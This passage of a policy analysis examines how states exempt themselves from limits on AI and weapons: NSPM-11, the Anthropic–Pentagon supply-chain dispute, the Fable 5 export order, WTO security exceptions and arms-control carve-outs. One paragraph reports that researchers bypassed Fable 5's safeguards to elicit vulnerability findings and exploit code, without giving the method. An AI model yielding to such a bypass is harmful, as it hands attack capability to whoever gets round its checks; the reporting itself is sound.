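Counting from 5 June, the 90-day deadlines in NSPM-11 fell on 3 September 2026 and the 120-day deadlines on 3 October. The classified annex, the governance policy and an update to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons (Directive 3000.09) were due on 3 September.

The directive dates from 2012 and had its last major revision in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official cites the directive as maintaining that "a human operator has always been in the loop". The requirement for appropriate judgment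 is looser and can allow a weapon to pick its own targets once someone has activated it.

No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. Tan (2026) argued in July, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, that the directive's definitions needed an update rather than a rewrite, but it is not known whether the Pentagon agrees. DefenseScoop reports in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) that the department has also said little about how it applied the old version or which weapons have gone through review.

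It is also unclear whether the agencies met the other deadlines. The annex would be secret in any case, and the memorandum calls for publication of the testing methods only "where appropriate". Nobody could sue over a delay, because NSPM-11, like Executive Order 14409, creates no enforceable right.

Work on the weapons has gone ahead before the policy is in place. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo with plans for a new four-star headquarters, which would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes and begin operating by 1 October 2027.

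### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also try to limit a state through the terms on which it sells a model. Anthropic did this, and the Pentagon's response was already being litigated when Trump signed NSPM-11. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under looser terms than those for commercial customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that these terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked the model, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

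In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

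On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The supply-chain risk label is more often applied to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

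The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on almost all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. She also found that the designation did not meet the statute's definition, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system.

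The evidence was awkward for the government. Its lawyers had dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The two restrictions were already in place when the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic a hostile party in a memo on 2 March, then wrote to Amodei two days later that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

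The other case, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed what it saw as a limited financial loss to one company against having judges manage military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion as holding that balancing the risks of a new technology is part of the secretary's job.

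The two courts differed most over what counted as the risk. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Katsas suggested at the May hearing that the Pentagon, even without its fear of a kill switch, could worry that the model was unpredictable. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, emphasized trust more, citing the prospect of "new red lines". All frontier models are unpredictable, so unpredictability cannot explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. The remaining explanation is the company's conduct in the negotiations, which Lin treated largely as protected speech and the government treats as evidence about Anthropic as a supplier.

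The Pentagon's position is partly reasonable. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael testified that Anthropic had told the Pentagon that officials would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, no commander could plan around such a requirement. But the remedy for an unsuitable contract is to buy from another supplier. Lin said the Pentagon was free to do this, and Amodei had offered to help. The designation went further and excluded Anthropic from other companies' defence work.

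CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, warns that the appeals ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force until the full court acts.

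A complete victory for Anthropic would make it eligible for contracts again but would not restore its restrictions. Hegseth told the company in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A private company's limit binds a state only while the state needs that company, and NSPM-11's preference for multiple suppliers makes the government less likely to need any one of them. Rival governments would have had little reason to rely on the limit anyway, since Anthropic itself couldn't check whether the Pentagon was complying.

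### Bills in Congress

A statute could impose limits that a president cannot revoke alone. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency and security testing for frontier models. Conner names the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address the risks of frontier models and the government's power to restrict them. Neither source describes any of the four as limiting the models that military or intelligence agencies build or use. Their definitions might still cover government systems, and that could change as the texts change.

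Members of Congress have raised military AI mainly by asking the Pentagon about its policies. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that lawmakers should think the matter through before they "just run head on into it, because bad things could happen".

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command gives Congress some leverage, because a new unified combatant command requires legislation. The Pentagon memo that Vincent obtained sets 31 December as the date for consulting Congress on the command's powers. It adds that, if Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

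## Export controls, which bind others more than the state that issues them

An export control requires a licence before anyone sends a listed item abroad or shares it with a foreigner. Breaking American export law can lead to 20 years in prison, so companies have good reason to obey. But because the rules govern transfers, a government can enforce them strictly and still build and use as much of the technology as it likes.

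### How an export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the US regulations. An exporter first finds the item's classification on a control list, then checks the destination, the end user (whoever will receive the item) and the end use. If that combination requires a licence and no exception applies, the exporter must apply to BIS, which may refuse.

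BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and does not publish them.

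Sharing technology inside the United States can count as exporting it. If a chip designer in California shows controlled technical files to a Chinese engineer at the next desk, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export is deemed to go to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign, so the same engineer could read the files freely if they had a green card.

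None of this limits what the American government does at home. If the California designer sells its chips to the NSA for a data centre in Maryland, the sale is not an export, so the NSA needs no export licence, whatever it trains on the chips.

### The current rules on chips and model weights

The rules on advanced chips last changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau sees a higher risk that buyers in these countries will pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips there without a licence if the exporter reports the shipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also restores earlier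 licence requirements for several groups of countries, including China.

Chinese companies used to be able to avoid the controls by renting computing power in a third country. Exporters now need a licence to ship chips to any country if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, would reach it. Data centres that already supply this much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

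The control list no longer has an entry specifically for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created one for the most advanced closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that the entry used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and exempted open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open ones. The rule's main compliance date was 15 May 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Commerce announced that month that it would rescind the rule, which it never enforced. It formally removed the entry in November 2026. A developer can therefore send weights abroad without a licence unless another control applies, such as an is-informed letter or a restriction on military users.

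Export controls can change quickly. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended for one year a rule that extended restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, which the bureau issued in 2026, prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027 and cites a statute that allows such changes without prior notice or comment.

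### Denial and mutual restraint

The stated aim of the November rule is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security also commits the United States to promoting American technology worldwide for legitimate commercial purposes. Neither the rule nor the press release limits the size of the models that American companies or agencies may train.

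Export controls are a policy of denial, in which one state keeps a capability from another. Under mutual restraint, each state limits itself in return for a similar limit on the other. Suppose state A refuses to sell state B the chips for very large training runs and then carries out ten such runs itself. A has kept its own rule, but B has no reason to expect restraint from A. If both states instead agree not to carry out such runs and exchange evidence that they are complying, each has some reason to hold back.

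Denial does not depend on trusting a rival, and one state can start it alone. If B falls far enough behind, A may also feel less pressure to cut corners on safety. But B has a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and once B succeeds, A loses its influence over B's training runs.

Export controls could also support restraint if suppliers made access depend on how buyers govern AI, as in Belfield's proposed chip agreement. A rival would see this as restraint only if the supplier's own military projects met the same standard. The November rule sorts buyers mainly by where they and their parent companies are based, and sets no such standard.

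### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cyber work. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the finding reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

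At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its central demand, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic obtain an individual licence before giving two of its models to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This included Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company responded by shutting off both models for everyone.

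Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said that Commerce had never used this power before.
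- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Section 744.22(b) fits the fear that foreign spies would use the models, but it is harder to see how it justifies cutting off a hospital in Norway. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk had a factual basis, yet calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. In Commerce's defence, a ban on users in China would do little if a Chinese officer could open an account through Norway. That supports strict identity checks, but it does not explain why Anthropic's own foreign researchers, whose identities the company knew, had to lose access.

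The two sides also disagreed about the facts. An official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the administration had first asked Anthropic, unsuccessfully, to pause the release. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, compared the jailbreak's effect to making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had exposed only minor, already known flaws. It later reported that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied foreign intelligence services little that this jailbreak would have given them.

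On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Commerce to ask for its evidence. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology for control. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

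Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. A second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees, and to organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American institutions, among them government agencies. Fable 5 remained restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

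On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing a BIS evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now presented". By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, and staff and compute to test them.

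### Whether access to a model is an export

The main legal objection to the June order is that using a model over the internet had not previously counted as an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over such access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had it.

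Harvard Law Review adds that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone does not reveal the technology. Commerce could reply that users can copy much of what a model does through distillation, which means collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. Ordinary software already raises a similar problem. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from the version a computer runs, yet under the regulations, sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

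Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, so working attack code that a model writes for a foreigner might be an export. This could justify controlling some answers. To bar every foreigner from asking anything, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point the two sides disputed.

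No court ruled on whether Commerce had exceeded its authority. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on that ground on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The November chip rule largely avoids the problem because it restricts remote computing by requiring a licence for the chips, which are shipped as physical goods.

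### Whether US agencies kept access

The June order did not formally restrict American agencies, because they are not foreign persons, but some lost access anyway when Anthropic shut the models down. In Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), one anonymous source said that some NSA analysts had been told they would lose Mythos. Another said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements.

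Such arrangements probably existed. In April 2026, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that the NSA had access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The US government belonged to the preview programme, and some of the programme's members kept access throughout, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, which cites a Bloomberg report. The two members the article names, Cisco and Dragos, are companies. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was invited to join but was then refused.

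But The Economist's defence editor, citing a US official, wrote that the NSA teams that test American networks by attacking them had lost Mythos because their authority came through the same programme. The accounts conflict, so it is not publicly known whether the NSA used some version throughout June, or which other agencies lost access. Government agencies were among the first to get Mythos 5 back on 26 June, ahead of almost all foreign users.

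HSF Kramer (2026) describes American policy as seeking "unfettered access to and control over AI" for the government while restricting access for people abroad. The order's wording and the June exemptions fit that description. But the shutdown showed that the government, which relied on a private company's servers, could not cut off foreigners without losing some access itself. A state that held the weights on its own computers would not have had this problem.

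### Exceptions in export regimes

Under the US export regulations, License Exception GOV lets American agencies ship many controlled items to their own offices and staff overseas without a licence. It also covers some items for cooperating governments. An exporter that supplies a US base in Germany may therefore face fewer formalities than one that supplies a German university.

Another exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers trusted partner countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security has approved the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and certain companies to receive advanced chips in the country without a licence. The announcement also notes the UAE's promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. A letter from Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office calls the UAE's change of status one of the most consequential for any country in recent years.

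Since 1996, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on dual-use exports, have agreed common lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods, and they tell one another about some of the licences they refuse. The arrangement is not a treaty, and its founding document leaves each decision to transfer an item to the "sole responsibility" of the member concerned. If France refuses to sell a listed item to a buyer, Italy may still sell it, though it may have to inform the others. Members can change the lists only by consensus, which gives Russia a veto, and China is not a member. The arrangement covers what members sell to others and does not stop them from using a listed item themselves.

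China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model on servers overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft would thus not restrict the kind of access that the United States cut off in June. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

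Neither report describes any limit on what Chinese agencies may build or use at home. The two governments have begun talks on AI, but so far each one's export rules restrict only what others can obtain from it.

### The security exception in trade law

Export bans conflict with a basic World Trade Organization (WTO) rule that generally forbids members to prohibit exports of goods. Governments defend their controls with Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". Those words make the article a self-judging clause of the kind Schill and Briese describe. But the article also lists the circumstances in which a member may act, including trade in arms or in supplies for a military establishment, and "war or other emergency in international relations".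 The main dispute is over who decides whether those circumstances exist.

A WTO panel first ruled on this in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Central Asia. Russia argued that the panel could not review its security measures, and the United States, as a third party, agreed. The panel rejected this argument, reasoning that the list of circumstances that justify such measures would have no purpose if a state could also decide for itself whether there was an emergency.

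The panel therefore decided for itself whether there was an emergency, which it defined as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. It let Russia define its own essential security interests, provided it did so in good faith, and judge whether the measures were necessary, as long as they could plausibly protect those interests. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine clearly met the panel's definition of an emergency.

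The United States lost on the same question in December 2022. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye had each challenged tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium that the first Trump administration had imposed on national security grounds. The United States argued that a worldwide glut of both metals threatened its producers. The panels held that this was not serious enough to be an emergency in international relations.

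The United States maintains that "which it considers" governs the whole provision, including the list, so a panel can only record that a member has invoked it. After the steel rulings, the Biden administration said this had been the American position for over 70 years and that it would not remove the tariffs. The argument has some merit, since trade adjudicators lack the intelligence reports and the democratic mandate to judge how dangerous a rival is. But on the American reading, a member could justify any tariff by calling it a security measure. In January 2023 the United States appealed the rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019. The appeal kept the rulings from becoming binding.

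American chip controls on China would have a reasonable chance of surviving a challenge under the panels' approach. The United States could point to heightened tension or to the chips' military uses, and a panel would leave it wide discretion over what is necessary. China requested consultations over the controls in December 2022, the first step in a WTO dispute. The worldwide ban on Fable 5 would have been harder to defend against a complaint from a country such as Norway. That case would probably have fallen under the WTO's agreement on services, which has a nearly identical security exception. A ruling would have come too late to help, since the steel panels took about four years and Commerce withdrew the Fable order in less than three weeks.

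## Exemptions written into arms control and other treaties

The security exception in trade law can cover almost any measure a government takes in an emergency. Arms control exemptions tend to cover something more specific, such as a vaccine, a submarine reactor or a guarded site. Some have lasted half a century, and one caused enough trouble that negotiators later removed it.

### Purpose tests and the biodefence projects of 2001

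The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and has 187 parties, according to UNODA's *About the Biological Weapons Convention*. Article I forbids parties to develop, produce or keep biological agents and toxins whose type or quantity cannot be justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The treaty has no list of banned germs. A vaccine laboratory may therefore keep a gram of anthrax, but not a tonne, because no vaccine programme needs that much. The drafters could hardly have banned the bacterium itself without stopping work on vaccines against it.

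A second paragraph of Article I bans weapons, equipment and delivery systems if their design is meant for using germs or toxins in war or with other hostile aims. It says nothing about protective purposes. That difference became important in September 2001, when journalists revealed three secret American projects:

- In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet that it feared was for sale abroad. The model had no fuse.
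- A Pentagon team assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercially available parts, to see whether terrorists could do the same. Both this project and Clear Vision used harmless substitutes for real germs.
- The Pentagon had drawn up plans to engineer a more potent variant of anthrax, which Russian scientists had been the first to make. It wanted to know whether the vaccine it was giving to soldiers would work against the variant.

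The Bush administration defended all this work as lawful. The Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* quotes the White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, as calling it "fully in accordance" with the convention. The Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, added that the work had undergone legal reviews and that Congress had been briefed on it. On this reading, whether the work is lawful depends on its purpose: a state can't design a detector or a vaccine without understanding the weapon it is meant to counter, and a bomblet with no fuse and a harmless filling is not designed for hostile use.

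Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, disputed the administration's reading. The best textual argument for her side is that the words "protective purposes" qualify only the ban on agents. If so, a party may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine but may not build a germ bomb for any reason, including research.

The administration had the better case on the anthrax plan, because testing a vaccine is plainly prophylactic and takes very little material. Its case was weakest on the bomblet, because a defensive researcher who wants to learn how well a bomblet spreads germs has to do much of what a weapons designer would do. The same justification can then be used for each further step. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* describes a wide gray area between banned and permitted work, and finds "threat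 assessment" less credibly defensive than work such as equipping hospitals.

Nobody had the authority to settle the question. The convention has no inspectors, and a party that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. In July 2001, weeks before the projects became public, the United States had rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and site visits. Clarke said the wish to keep the projects secret had "absolutely" nothing to do with the rejection, but she also said the protocol would "make it very hard to do biodefense". That objection is hard to separate from the wish for secrecy, since secret projects were part of American biodefence.

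The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have kept its purpose test as it was in 1972, even after the Soviet Union used permitted research as cover for a vast illegal programme. They could hardly drop the test without also banning medical work. They could have added a way to check purpose, but they have not agreed on one.

### Submarine fuel and nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153, is the template for safeguards agreements. Its first paragraph applies safeguards to material in "all peaceful nuclear activities". A submarine reactor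 is military but is not a weapon, so the treaty neither bans it nor clearly places its fuel under inspection.

Under paragraph 14, a state that wants to use safeguarded material in a military activity the treaty does not ban must first tell the agency. It must confirm that the use breaks no earlier promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that it will not make explosives from the material while it is outside safeguards. The state and the agency then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, when safeguards will stop and resume. The agency stays informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material. But its consent covers only matters such as timing and reporting, and it does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

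This is a derogation with a procedure and a record, and it requires far more of a state than Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act does. An inspector would know how much uranium had gone into the submarines but would have limited ability to check that it was still there.

No state has yet put paragraph 14 into practice. Canada considered buying nuclear submarines in the late 1980s but gave up the plan. Australia, Brazil and South Korea are now each negotiating with the agency, under articles whose numbers vary by agreement.

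Australia plans to acquire eight submarines through AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, puts the enrichment of their fuel at 93 to 97.3 percent, which is weapons grade. According to an objection that the IAEA circulated to its members, the fuel would total an estimated 4 tonnes, enough for 160 nuclear explosive devices under the agency's rule of thumb of 25 kilograms of such uranium per device.

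The three governments reply that the fuel will arrive in welded power units, and that using it in a weapon would require chemical processing in facilities that Australia lacks and has promised not to build. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna has told other members that under the three governments' cooperation agreement, which entered into force in January 2025, no nuclear material may reach Australia until Australia has an arrangement with the IAEA. Australia and the IAEA were still negotiating that arrangement in June 2026. The mission's *Agenda item 11* (2026) adds that inspectors had already visited relevant sites and taken environmental samples.

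Brazil is developing its own submarine, with low-enriched fuel. In December 2021 it told the IAEA that it wanted to discuss "special procedures" under Article 13 of its agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and ABACC, the joint Brazilian-Argentine inspection agency. It submitted its first proposal in May 2022 (Brazil 2022). In 2026 it told the NPT review conference that senior officials from both agencies had visited the facilities, but it did not announce an agreement (Brazil 2026). Rauf reports that these talks had made more initial progress than Australia's, though other states still did not clearly understand the procedures in either case.

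South Korea formally asked for consultations in September 2026, as The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reports, and hopes to launch its first nuclear submarine in the mid-2030s. Rauf recalls that in 2004 the IAEA found that South Korean scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without declaring it, which the agency called "a matter of serious concern". The experiments were small and had ended by then, but they still make it harder for South Korea's neighbours to trust it with several decades of unsafeguarded fuel.

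Rauf calls paragraph 14 a loophole and expects it to leave thousands of kilograms of enriched uranium outside safeguards. The AUKUS partners answer, in the Australian mission's *Agenda item 7* (2026), that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval propulsion. The history supports them, since Rauf himself explains in InDepthNews that the countries behind the treaty's limit to "peaceful" activities later helped get paragraph 14 into the template. The exemption can still be dangerous even though it was deliberate. The reactors are sealed for life, so the fuel could stay out of the normal system for as long as a submarine is in service, and Rauf asks whether a future Australian government could reverse the promises not to enrich or reprocess.

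Governments also disagree about who may approve an arrangement. On 18 November 2026, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, told the IAEA's board that the board and all member states should decide how to monitor South Korea's fuel. Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026) reports the US reply that the agency already has the authority to negotiate. The AUKUS partners say that the board will receive Australia's finished arrangement "for appropriate action", which doesn't make clear whether the board could reject it. China has an obvious interest in delaying its rivals' submarines, but its procedural point has some force because the first arrangement will probably be a model for later ones.

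### Exclusions the United States wrote for itself

The NPT treats five states, including the United States, as nuclear-weapon states and does not require them to accept safeguards. In the 1960s this was a serious obstacle for industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan, which did not want inspectors in their power stations while American plants stayed closed to inspection. In December 1967 President Johnson tried to answer this complaint by offering to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA, "excluding only those with direct national security significance".

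The same phrase appears in the US version of the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access. Article 1.b excludes any case where inspectors would gain access to activities of direct national security significance, or to associated locations or information. The standard text for states without nuclear weapons has no such exclusion. An American defence procurement rule, *National security exclusion*, confirms that the United States may declare exclusions "unilaterally". If a contractor reports that the protocol might require it to declare some of its work, the Pentagon's programme manager carries out a security assessment. The IAEA has no say in the result, so the clause is self-judging in practice.

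Congress added further limits. The U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities* bars the declaration or inspection under the protocol of any Defense or Energy Department site with direct national security significance, even if the department no longer uses it. Another section restricts wide-area environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect air, water or soil across a region to look for traces of nuclear work. Among other conditions, the sampling must not give the IAEA access to anything of direct national security significance.

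The IAEA loses little evidence to these exclusions, because its inspectors in Australia are looking for signs of a weapons programme, whereas the United States is known to have one and the treaty allows it. Congress described American participation as "completely voluntary" in the U.S. Code and gave encouraging other states as a reason for it. The protocol has been in force since 2009 with its exclusion intact.

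The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 imposes the same ban on every party. Any party may request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site on another party's territory. The inspected state can protect unrelated secrets during the visit, but the convention gives it no right to refuse the inspection, and Article XXII forbids reservations to the convention's articles. In 1998, Congress nevertheless passed an implementing act that allowed the president to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests.

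A president who used this power to refuse an inspection would comply with American law but violate the convention. Other governments accepted the exclusion in the Additional Protocol when the IAEA's board approved the text, but none agreed to this power of refusal. The Senate also insisted that samples collected in the United States not be sent to foreign laboratories. Congress has kept the power in law, but no party is known to have requested a challenge inspection anywhere, so it remains unclear whether a president would refuse one.

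### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1950s and 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosives to dig canals and harbours and to release natural gas from rock. The United States carried out 27 tests for these purposes in Project Plowshare, and the Soviet Union carried out more than 120. Article II of the NPT forbids states without nuclear weapons to acquire any "nuclear explosive devices", whatever their purpose, but Article V promises them the benefits of peaceful explosions carried out by others, a provision that reflects these hopes.

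India never joined the NPT, so neither article applied to it. It had made a narrower promise to Canada, which supplied the CIRUS research reactor in the 1950s on the condition that India use it and its products only for peaceful purposes. The United States supplied heavy water for the reactor on similar terms. Neither agreement stated whether an explosion could be peaceful. Canada warned India in 1971 that it would regard any nuclear explosion as a breach, but India did not accept that interpretation.

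On 18 May 1974, India detonated a device under the Rajasthan desert with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Critics could not dismiss the label as absurd, because the United States and the Soviet Union were running programmes under the same name. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to tighten their export rules. Raja Ramanna, who had led the work, admitted in 1997 that the test "was not all that peaceful".

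A test based on intended purpose works tolerably for anthrax because the quantity gives some clue to the purpose. It fails for nuclear explosives because the same device can be used to dig a harbour or destroy one, and its designers learn much the same from either use. Frontier AI may be closer to the nuclear case, since an inspector could infer little from the size of a training run about whether the model was meant for defence or attack.

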